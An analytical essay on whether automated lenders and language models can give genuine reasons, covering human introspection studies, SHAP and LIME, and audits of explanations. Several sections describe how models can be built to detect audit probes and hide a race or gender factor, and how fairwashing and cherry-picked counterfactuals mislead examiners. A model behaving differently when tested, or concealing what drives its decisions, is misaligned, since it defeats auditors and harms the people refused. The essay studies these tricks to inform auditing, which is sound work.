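The strongest reply to Graff and Taylor is that people already give and ask for the reasons of companies and committees, which have no single mind. If a bank can have a reason for closing a branch, a model's lack of a mind like ours seems a poor objection to saying that the model has reasons.

Such reasons can be odd, as committee decisions show. Suppose a committee of three decides on loans, and each member will approve a loan only if the applicant has a high enough income and a clean credit record.

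| Member | Income high enough? | Record clean? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Lend |
| Second | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Third | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

A committee can refuse an applicant by two votes to one even though a majority thinks the income is high enough and a majority thinks the record is clean. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Each member has a reason for her vote, but the committee has no ground for refusal that most of its members accept.

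The committee can still acquire a reason. Its members could vote on each question separately and let the answers decide, which would lead them to lend. Or they could agree on a text, as Judge J did with his colleagues, and stand by it. The chair would then have to answer questions about it, and the next applicant could quote it to them. We attribute reasons to committees because they can do these things. When a committee can't, as after a secret ballot, people hesitate to say what its reason was.

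The reply therefore defeats one argument against models. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) holds that language models lack a unified perspective from which to endorse or disown their outputs. The three-member committee lacks one too, at least before it agrees on a text. A person has reasons even though no neuron treats anything as a reason, so a model can't be ruled out just because it consists of weights, while a committee consists of people who have reasons of their own. The test is whether the whole can answer for a ground and correct itself when the ground fails. A credit-scoring model does neither, but the lender that uses it can do both, so the comparison with a committee better supports attributing reasons to the lender than to the model.

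### Whether a language model can give its word

Language models are a harder case than credit scores because they write in the first person. When a model writes to a manager, "I ranked her last because she has no experience," the sentence has the grammatical form of a reason. If the model can really assert this, perhaps it can also be sincere.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, lists more than half a dozen authors who think chatbots make assertions. Two of them, Freiman and Miller, point out that passengers learn of a delay from an airport loudspeaker in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement, so it is unclear why only one should count as an assertion. Almotahari answers that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, which requires a disposition to take the listener's goal properly into account. We owe this kind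 of respect to anyone who shows it to us in a shared task. Since we do not owe it to present-day language models, Almotahari concludes that they are not cooperating and so, in this sense, cannot assert. They may be more like reliable clocks, from which people can learn the time without taking anyone's word for it. Mallory (2023) similarly compares chatbots to measuring devices, and thinks people can learn from them while only making believe that they speak.

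Almotahari admits that using "assertion" in this sense is partly a choice of terminology. The argument also depends on our already knowing that we owe models no respect, which people who think models have moral standing would dispute.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, rely on sanctions instead. They hold that a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think a model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, and one tuned for correctness may meet it but still fails the second. An employee caught inventing reasons for refusals can lose her job. People can stop believing a chatbot and give it bad ratings, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that neither is bad for the chatbot, because it has no interests.

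Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that whether a model has reasons to report depends on its standing in a practice. To commit to a claim, one must belong to a practice where others can challenge the claim and one bears the consequences if it fails. No behaviour could show that a model has this standing, so better reports about its own workings would not provide it. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, pressed Claude Sonnet on its answer about whether governments should ban AI companions. The model could discuss revising its position but did not clearly withdraw anything. This result covers only one answer from one model, and on Fenoglio's view even a clear withdrawal would not have shown that the model had the required standing. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it to AI systems.

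*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models grasp what assertion demands, using sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The models mostly recognised that the sentence was odd. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models' acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points with their reasoning mode on and 40 with it off.

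The researchers then asked the models what they would say in various situations and, separately, what situation a speaker must be in to say each sentence. The answers did not match, because the models based their answers on belief when speaking, but when listening they attributed the paradoxical sentence to people who, by the models' own standard, would never have said it. Some models named Moore in more than 89 percent of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". The sample was eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5, and did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The result does not show that models have no beliefs to express, but it does mean that a model's correct judgments about sincere speech are poor evidence that its own speech is sincere.

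*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the opposite side. It holds that an agent responds to reasons if, in at least some situations, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. Current language models arguably do this already, because they could not handle demanding conversations without keeping track of what their users want and why. If a system can respond to a user's reasons, the argument goes, it might respond to its own. This last step is the weak one, because a system can track Steve's reasons for wanting a loan without having any of its own for refusing him. But if language models do respond to reasons, Graff's argument is stronger against a credit score than against a language model that changes its recommendation when given a good argument.

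Many philosophers avoid the issue by treating a chatbot as a proxy through which the company speaks. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts this for simple cases. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he imagines a future Alexa that goes on learning in its owner's home. Asked to turn on the oven, it says "Ok, sure!" and then forgets. The device isn't defective, and Amazon could neither predict nor control the mistake, so he thinks nobody is responsible for what Alexa said. Löhr concludes that we must either extend responsibility to some chatbots or admit that they do not really speak, and he prefers the first.

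A lender that refuses an applicant a loan owes them its reasons, whether or not it uses a chatbot to deliver them. If the chatbot tells the applicant something false because it is still learning, that explains the mistake, but the lender is responsible because it let the chatbot answer when it could have sent a letter checked by an employee.

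## Whether human decision-makers meet the standard

If a loan officer refuses Steve's application herself, she can usually tell him why, but she may be wrong. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use this point to defend black-box models. They argue that people also explain their decisions afterwards, giving reasons that may not be the ones they acted on, so it is unfair to hold machines to a higher standard.

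Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if so, people who think opaque AI should be more transparent are mistaken. A critic can attack either premise.

Zerilli and colleagues mainly argue against a 2018 report from a UK House of Lords committee. The report opposed any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could produce "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. In law, medicine and finance, the committee wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems even if these were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people in these fields do not meet that standard. Someone checking a loan application may decide in the first few seconds because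 the applicant is well dressed. A judge who has settled on a fair result may search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth, although much of that view may rest on impressions the judge could not describe.

They still support a right to an explanation, and they think the standard should rise with the stakes and be the same for people and machines. They allow that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI could do much better than people, but they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

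Experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that many people apply a double standard, demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. As Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

### Stockings, photographs and moral opinions

Much of the evidence against human self-knowledge goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In a study presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone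 denied it.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled how often students gave the expected answer, here "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. When asked why they had said "Tide", students replied that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. But about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, so some of these explanations may have been right.

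Nisbett and Wilson found that people who had only read about an experiment named much the same influences as those who had taken part. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly cause it. If they are right, the loan officer is in a similar position to the parole clerk who looked for a pattern in the judge's rulings, and her explanation will be correct when the plausible cause is also the real one.

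Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that the shoppers in their study may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed a related experiment and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes. A more recent critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection.

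The stockings are a good example of that confusion. Suppose a shopper says she chose the last pair because it felt softest. Looking from left to right may have made it seem softest. If so, her belief was false, but it was still her reason for choosing that pair. Position would help explain her choice, as tiredness helps explain a careless refusal. The study is therefore better evidence that people miss influences on their decisions than that they misreport their motivating reasons. Steve would still want to know if the officer's dislike of his accent had made his debts look worse to her, even if she could truthfully say that she refused him because of his debts.

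Later experiments tested motivating reasons more directly. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Including switches they said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26 percent.

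Some participants defended the wrong photograph by citing a feature that only that face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so the feature cannot have been their reason. Others mentioned something about the face they had actually chosen, and many comments were too general to match to either face. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones, so a listener could not have used these qualities to tell which explanations were false. These results do not show that people also invent their reasons when nobody has switched the photographs.

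People presumably care more about their moral opinions than about a stranger's face. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people a paper survey of moral statements, then secretly reversed the wording of two statements the participants had already rated. When they discussed their answers, 69 percent missed at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued clearly for the opposite of at least one view they had just expressed.

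Some of these people may have noticed the trick and said nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments with 64 people that measured pupil size, which increases with surprise. Participants' pupils widened when they saw a switched picture, whether or not they reported the switch, and some later admitted noticing switches they had not mentioned. The researchers call their evidence of unspoken detection conclusive. That seems right for the switches people later identified, but a wider pupil alone may only mean that the person registered something, not that they knew what was wrong.

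People also report more switches when they have reason to doubt the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues had an actor fix a fake computer error partway through the task. On the next switched photograph, 44 percent of participants reported the switch if the actor had seemed incompetent, compared with 11 percent if he had seemed competent. By the last switched photograph, the difference was no longer statistically significant. People's apparent ignorance of their own choices is therefore partly deference to the experimenter. But if they notice the switch and still give reasons for preferring a photograph they didn't choose, their explanation is insincere, which is hardly better for anyone relying on it.

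### Judges before and after a meal

A 2011 study of parole rulings is often cited as proof that judges are no better. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, in *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges ruled in prisoners' favour about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after a food break. The researchers suggested that making decisions tires judges, who then fall back on refusal, the easier option.

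Babic and Cohen cite this study together with a published criticism by Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, who found that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. These prisoners succeeded 15 percent of the time, against 35 percent for those with lawyers. That difference alone is too small to explain the fall from 65 percent to almost nothing, and Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016, the psychologist Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce part of the fall. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to end the session with refusals.

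The study is therefore weak evidence that hunger or tiredness decides parole. It is not direct evidence about self-knowledge, because the researchers did not ask the judges for their reasons. A prisoner's place in the session predicted the ruling, much as race helped to predict COMPAS scores, and in both cases something else may explain the connection. Hill's first premise is too simple, because an auditor can rerun a case through a model but not through a judge. This often makes a model's reasons easier to test, though a person's may be easier to understand.

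### What people cannot do and what they could do better

Babic and Cohen answer the double-standard argument with the principle that "ought implies can." This principle excuses judges, who often cannot report their own motives, but not an institution that could have chosen an interpretable model.

Babic and Cohen's imaginary law school could divide an applicant's LSAT score by 100, divide her grade average by 2, and admit her if the two add up to more than 3.5. An applicant with a score of 175 and an average of 3.8 gets 1.75 + 1.9 = 3.65 and is admitted. Anyone can state this rule completely, but no judge could state completely how they arrived at a sentence. Zerilli and colleagues allowed an exception for cases like this, and their argument fails wherever a simple model works well enough. The example is less useful against their argument where a simple model does not. Babic and Cohen point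 out that a rule using 10,000 facts about each applicant would no longer guide anyone.

The principle may also require more of people than Babic and Cohen suggest. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues in which participants detected 33 percent of switches in the ordinary procedure but 80 percent when an interviewer first helped them recall how they had chosen. If a careful interview improves self-reports that much, it is too strong to say that judges and loan officers who give the wrong reason cannot give the right one.

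This supports another reply to the double-standard argument, that human misreporting should be corrected rather than used as the standard for automated systems. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who knew about the effect of position would try to overcome it. A lender can keep Steve's voice and photograph from the officer who reads his file, so that she cannot be wrong about their influence. Zerilli and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue when the person gave a reason, even an empty one such as "because I have to make copies". They use it to show that committees may accept poor justifications. But if people are so easily satisfied, that is a reason to check explanations more carefully, whether they come from a person or an automated system.

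The double-standard argument is still useful to a lender choosing between an officer and a model today. If neither one's explanation for refusing Steve is reliable, opacity is not a reason to prefer the officer. That doesn't mean Steve should accept a false letter from either. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend stricter standards for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

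### Reasons that commit the person who gives them

The philosopher Uwe Peters objected in 2022 that the double-standard argument overlooks what people do after giving a reason. Suppose a recruiter tells an applicant that she rejected him for lack of experience. If she hires someone with less experience the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. People learn to expect such criticism as they grow up, so they tend to act in line with the reasons they have given. A reason that was false when the recruiter gave it can therefore become true of her later decisions. Philosophers call this "mindshaping". An explanation program does not affect a black-box model this way, because its output does not go back into the model.

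Peters finds support in experiments that seem to show how unreliable people's explanations are. In follow-up studies, participants who had defended a switched photograph tended to choose the face they had defended when they saw the pair again. In another experiment, researchers led people to believe that they had supported the opposite of a policy they had rated favourably. Many accepted this, and their changed opinion persisted a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. Even if some participants had noticed the trick, they still acted later in line with what they had said.

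The same difference matters when a stated reason is only correlated with the real one. A model might predict reoffending from ethnicity, while an explanation program cites age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer finds the error. A parole officer who made the same mistake about her own reasons would tend to start using age, because she had said that she did.

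Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, and he knew of no experiment that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. His evidence that people usually keep to the reasons they give is that others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. That may be true among colleagues, but loan applicants seldom see each other's letters. The judge who cites a lack of remorse only against Black defendants could do so for years before anyone noticed.

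A commitment also governs only the decisions made after it. If a loan officer refuses Steve because of his accent, blames his debts and afterwards becomes strict about debts, Steve can pay his off and reapply with a better chance. But he won't find out about the accent, so he can't complain about it. The officer will also refuse applicants with heavy debts whom she would once have approved, because of a reason she made up for Steve.

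### When a rationalization is worth having

Making up reasons may even be useful. In *Rationalization Is Rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people act partly on habit, instinct and social norms, which can contain useful information that a person has never put into words. When people invent beliefs and desires that would have made their action sensible, and then adopt them, some of that information becomes available to their reasoning. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction" because the invented reasons did not cause the action but can improve later decisions.

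Suppose an experienced loan officer turns down an application because she feels vaguely uneasy about it. She later decides that the applicant's stated income was too high for his job. This may not be what bothered her, but if such mismatches are often a sign of fraud, she can now look for them deliberately and teach a trainee to do the same. This helps only if her unease was reliable. If she was reacting to the applicant's accent, her new policy is based on prejudice, even though it looks reasonable.

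A program such as LIME also extracts a simple pattern from complicated behaviour, but the model goes on scoring applicants as before, so Cushman's argument gives no reason to think that a post hoc explanation improves the model it describes. The explanation can help people who are able to change the model, as when LIME showed students that a classifier was using snow to identify wolves. But it has to be accurate, because developers with a false account of their model will probably try to fix the wrong thing. An officer can benefit even from a false account of her past decision, because she then acts on it.

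### Binding a model to its letters

Peters writes that explanation systems *currently* lack this effect on the models they explain, but a lender could try to give them it. The lender's developers could take each refusal letter, change the stated factor in the applicant's file by the stated amount, and retrain the model to approve the altered file. If the retraining works, a wrong letter about debts becomes correct, at least for the next applicant like Steve. Peters expects this to defeat the purpose of a black box, because forcing the model to follow simple explanations would sacrifice the accuracy the lender bought it for.

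Something else can go wrong in the case of applicants A and B, whose lender multiplied income by savings. In A's letter, income had a weight of 9 and savings a weight of 2, and in B's letter the weights were reversed. Suppose the lender retrains its model to apply one letter's formula to everyone and keeps the cut-off at 20.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Original rule | A's formula for everyone | B's formula for everyone |
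|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 67 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 18 | 67 | 18 |

If the model follows A's letter, B gets a loan and A does not, while A gets the loan if it follows B's letter. Neither change reflects new evidence about who will repay. The lender could avoid this by retraining only on small changes to one factor at a time, but for A and B the original rule already matched the letters on such changes. Retraining is useful when a letter misdescribes how the model treats cases close to the applicant's. When a letter is wrong only because it presents a local approximation as the general rule, it would be better to correct the letter.

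A successfully retrained model would behave consistently with the reasons in its letters, which removes much of the difference that Peters describes. But the model would not have made a commitment, as the recruiter does. She can notice when she is about to contradict herself, whereas the developers have to find each mismatch and retrain the model again. If a language model writes both the decision and the reason, they would also have to check that its reasons don't become too vague for any decision to contradict.

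The lender can make a commitment without changing the model. It could promise A a loan if A's income rises to 2.3 points within a year and nothing else changes. This would cost the lender nothing, because the original rule would approve A anyway. But if the lender promised to honour the whole formula, A could spend savings on the course, which counts in A's favour under the formula but not under the rule. The lender would then have to make a loan that its own model would reject. Because the lender would bear the cost of the error in its explanation, it would have a good reason to test its letters before sending them and to state their limits.

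Such a promise would constrain the lender more than a loan officer is constrained by the fear of seeming inconsistent. An applicant could enforce it without seeing anyone else's letter, and it would still hold if the lender updated its model during the year. It would also give Steve advice he could rely on, although the letter's explanation of the original refusal could still be false.

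## Whether an explanation can be checked against the computation

Even if the lender keeps every promise in its letter, Steve won't know whether the letter gave the real cause of the refusal. To find out, someone has to compare the letter with what the model did. There are several ways to compare them, and an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

### Outputs, changes and steps

The simplest test compares outputs. An auditor treats the explanation as a rule, applies it to cases the model has already decided, and counts how often the results match. ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS scores showed the weakness of this test, because race can help predict a score even if the program that calculated it never used race.

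A harder test is whether the auditor can use the explanation to correctly predict the model's output after changing one entry in a file. This test would catch an explanation that cited race when the model did not use it.

The most demanding test is whether the explanation matches the model's internal steps, the quantities it calculated on the way to its output. An explanation can match the model's outputs and predict how they change without passing this test. For example, two lenders might both score applicants by multiplying income points by savings points, but use programs that calculate the product differently. An explanation that correctly describes one program's steps would predict both lenders' scores, even though it would be wrong about how the other program calculated them.

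| Step | First lender's program | Second lender's program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 9 = 18 | 2 + 9 = 11 and 2 − 9 = −7 |
| 2 | | 11² = 121 and (−7)² = 49 |
| 3 | | (121 − 49) ÷ 4 = 18 |

The longer route always gives the product, so both programs give the same result for every applicant. They also respond in the same way to any change in an applicant's details, since a change only replaces one input with another. If A's income rises to 3, both programs give 27. But "the program worked out the gap between income and savings" is true only of the second lender's program. Nobody could tell which program a lender has just by running it, so someone would have to read the code.

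A program could look up each applicant's gender and send men and women down separate branches that apply the same rule. Gender would then make no difference to any decision, but a programmer could later change one branch. An auditor who only ran the program would have no warning of this.

### SHAP and the choice of reference

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, also works by running the model. It compares the applicant with one or more reference people and divides the difference in score among the inputs. The program starts with a reference person's values, switches them to the applicant's one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each switch. Because the change can depend on the order of the switches, the program averages over all possible orders.

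In symbols, the contribution of input j is

Φⱼ = sum over J of [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

where d is the number of inputs and J runs through every set of inputs that leaves out j. The value v(J) is the score when the inputs in J have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference person's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in J come before j. With two inputs there are two orders, and each counts for half.

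Here is the calculation for A, whose score is 18, with two reference people. The first has 5 points for income and 5 for savings, and the second has 1 for income and 10 for savings.

| Reference person | Order of switching | Scores along the way | Change from income | Change from savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | Income first | 25, 10, 18 | −15 | +8 |
| (5, 5) | Savings first | 25, 45, 18 | −27 | +20 |
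| (5, 5) | **Average** | | **−21** | **+14** |
| (1, 10) | Income first | 10, 20, 18 | +10 | −2 |
| (1, 10) | Savings first | 10, 9, 18 | +9 | −1 |
| (1, 10) | **Average** | | **+9.5** | **−1.5** |

In each comparison, the contributions add up to the difference in score. A scored 7 less than the person at (5, 5), and −21 + 14 = −7. A scored 8 more than the person at (1, 10), and 9.5 − 1.5 = 8. Both explanations are correct, but they compare A with different people. A letter about what counted against A would list income in the first case and savings in the second, although neither A nor the rule has changed.

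The lender would also refuse someone at (1, 10), so that person may seem an odd reference for explaining A's refusal. Even if the lender could use only approved applicants as references, it would still have plenty of choice. For example, someone at (2, 11) scores 22 and gets a loan. That person has the same income as A, so the explanation would attribute the whole shortfall of 4 points to savings.

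SHAP contributions are also a poor guide to what an applicant should change. Measured against a baseline of (5, 5), savings contribute +14 in A's favour, but one more point of savings would get A the loan.

The choice of reference data can even hide a forbidden factor. Suppose a lender takes 5 points off every woman's score. If its explanation program compares a woman with men, gender can contribute −5. If it compares her only with other women, gender contributes zero, because replacing her gender with theirs changes nothing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two population groups. Changing the reference data from one group to everybody moved the attribution almost completely from one feature to another.

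### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

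The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. In 86 percent of responses to a survey about how to settle such conflicts, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

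The example of A's two reference people shows that two explanations can conflict without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and alter inputs in the same way, because otherwise they calculate different quantities and agreement would be surprising.

Agreement between explanation methods also doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, which is reasonable for an analyst deciding where to look more closely. But *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) had already given developers a way to train a model so that different methods agree when explaining it. A lender could do the same, and its explanations would then agree whether or not they were faithful.

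An explanation method can also appear more stable than it is. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how grouping ages into bands affects explanations from LIME and SHAP. LIME's explanations seemed less affected, but they varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs on the same case, so random noise may have hidden a real effect.

A lender can also change the explanation by changing the model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets and kept only the cases on which all five agreed. In 35.4 percent of the pairwise comparisons between models, SHAP's feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. For COMPAS defendants whom a tree-based model and a linear model both rated high-risk, the main factor was previous convictions in the tree-based model and age in the linear one.

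Such models match only on the cases compared, though Thackshanaramana describes their predictive behaviour as identical. To calculate SHAP values, a program also runs the models on inputs that combine data from different people, where their outputs may differ. The paper's proof relies on the fact that SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the data. The two programs that multiply income by savings would therefore always get the same SHAP values. So the experiment shows that two models can agree on thousands of past cases and still depend on different factors, but it does not show that SHAP detects hidden steps.

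The paper proposes averaging the agreement between several models and not treating any single explanation as definitive when the average is below 0.5. A lender that found a low average would learn that its choice of model affects the reasons in its letters. But if the lender's own model relied on Steve's debts, the lender should tell him so, even if four other models would have refused him for something else.

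### Explanations that hide a forbidden factor

These disagreements arise without anybody cheating, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest developer could exploit the way both programs probe a model. Many of the altered files they create look unlike any real person's, so a developer can train a detector to recognise them. The researchers built models that judged real-looking files only by race, or only by gender for German loan applications, and switched to a harmless factor when a file looked artificial.

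On the COMPAS data, LIME ranked the harmless factor first for every defendant in the test set, and for 84 percent of them SHAP no longer ranked race first. On the loan applications, the trick worked on LIME in 91 percent of cases and on SHAP in 85 percent. The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions about real people as the openly biased models, while those built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased models in 75 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

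The trick defeats tests that use unrealistic changes. An auditor who changed only the gender on a real loan application would have a better chance of exposing the model, because the application would still look real.

In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues described a related deception they called "fairwashing". According to a survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), their method leaves the unfair model unchanged and fits a surrogate model that closely imitates its decisions but looks fair. Later work covered by the survey found that fairwashing can succeed even when the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post hoc explanations.

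Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tested defences by repeating the COMPAS experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias substantially better. This fits Slack and colleagues' earlier finding that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. A developer who knew which combination the auditor used could presumably try to fool that too.

A lender can also mislead people using only true explanations. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine that Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. He tells her she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. But the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change as few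 things as possible, but he gave Alice one with two changes to avoid mentioning gender.

Bob's explanation would pass a test of its predictions, since Alice did what it said and got the loan. Her complaint is about the explanation he withheld. In an experiment on census data, Hinns and colleagues had a simulated provider avoid explanations that mentioned sex or marital status while claiming that it only minimised the number of changes. An auditor who checked ten cases would have found nothing wrong, but among 100 cases, eight showed that the provider's claim was false.

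### When the explainer and the decision subject are opponents

Bordt and colleagues think such problems make post hoc explanations unsuitable for disputes. They distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most accurate explanation she can get, but a bank that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision would rather give an explanation he can't use against it.

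A bank can influence the explanation of a loan decision by choosing the explanation method and its settings, the reference data and, within limits, the model itself. Each choice may look reasonable. For a typical black-box model trained on the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if..." for each applicant. They conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, so an examiner cannot accuse the bank of having chosen the wrong one.

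An examiner who can run the model and the explanation program on cases of her choice can test whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call this "a kind of weak 'sincerity'", though it concerns the output and not anybody's beliefs. But an examiner with that much access could look for discrimination in the model directly, and they advise her to ignore the bank's explanations.

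Explanations are much harder to check for outsiders who cannot run the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider applicants who pool their files, decisions and explanations. Each explanation comes with a simple rule and a region of similar people to whom the rule should apply, and the group checks how often the rule and the model disagree there. The number of cases they need is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. If an applicant's explanation covers one person in ten, a pool of 1,000 applicants will include about 100 who can help test it. If it covers one in a million, even a pool of 100,000 will probably include nobody else it covers.

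The region an explanation covers can be very small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which a linear explanation of certain cases either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. Their analysis does not cover SHAP, which has no such region, and they stress that an explanation could pass this kind of audit and still mislead.

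The argument about opposed interests is convincing, but the lack of a unique true reason doesn't make all reasons equally good. Either income or savings can explain A's refusal, depending on the reference, but A's postcode can't, because the rule doesn't use it. An examiner who could run the model would have good evidence against a letter that cited the postcode. Explanations can also help her even if she doesn't take them on trust. In *XAudit*'s (2022) experiments, they considerably reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, though the study left open what happens when the explanations are wrong.

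### What the remedies can certify

The usual reply to these problems is to use an interpretable model. If A's lender publishes its rule, A can check any plan by hand. Publishing the code would also reveal the internal steps. Neither would prove that the lender used the published version. Publication also would not settle which factor to blame, since the calculations with the two reference people already used a fully disclosed rule. But A could do those calculations too, and would not have to accept the lender's choice of reference person. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposing interests.

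*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a design for decisions that involve language models. The language model would extract facts from a claimant's documents, and the reasoning would use a network of explicit probabilities that experts had approved in advance. A claimant could then challenge a particular link in the network. The design is only a proposal, and Leonelli says that translating language into the network's variables is still unsolved. The reasoning could therefore be fully visible and still start from a fact that the language model had misread.

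Another approach is to look for explanations with formal guarantees. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the decision itself. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some previously possible pattern of results for other people.

SHAP values fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can put any finite number of other applicants into tiny compartments, give each applicant any result, and leave A's SHAP values unchanged. If A knows that the tree is limited to, for example, three levels of questions, and so to eight compartments, the same values do rule out some patterns of results. The test is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out for certain, and an "uninformative" explanation could still make some patterns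 much less likely.

Günther and colleagues also show that a rule with no exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. A's lender could truthfully say that it refuses everyone with no more than 2 points for income and no more than 9 for savings. The score rises with both, so nobody in that group can score more than 2 × 9 = 18, which proves the rule. A rule that holds for 99 percent of the group guarantees nothing about a particular person, who might be an exception. For a large model, someone with access would have to construct the proof, because testing more cases can't rule out an untested exception. Even a proven rule doesn't reveal the model's internal steps or show that the refusals are fair.

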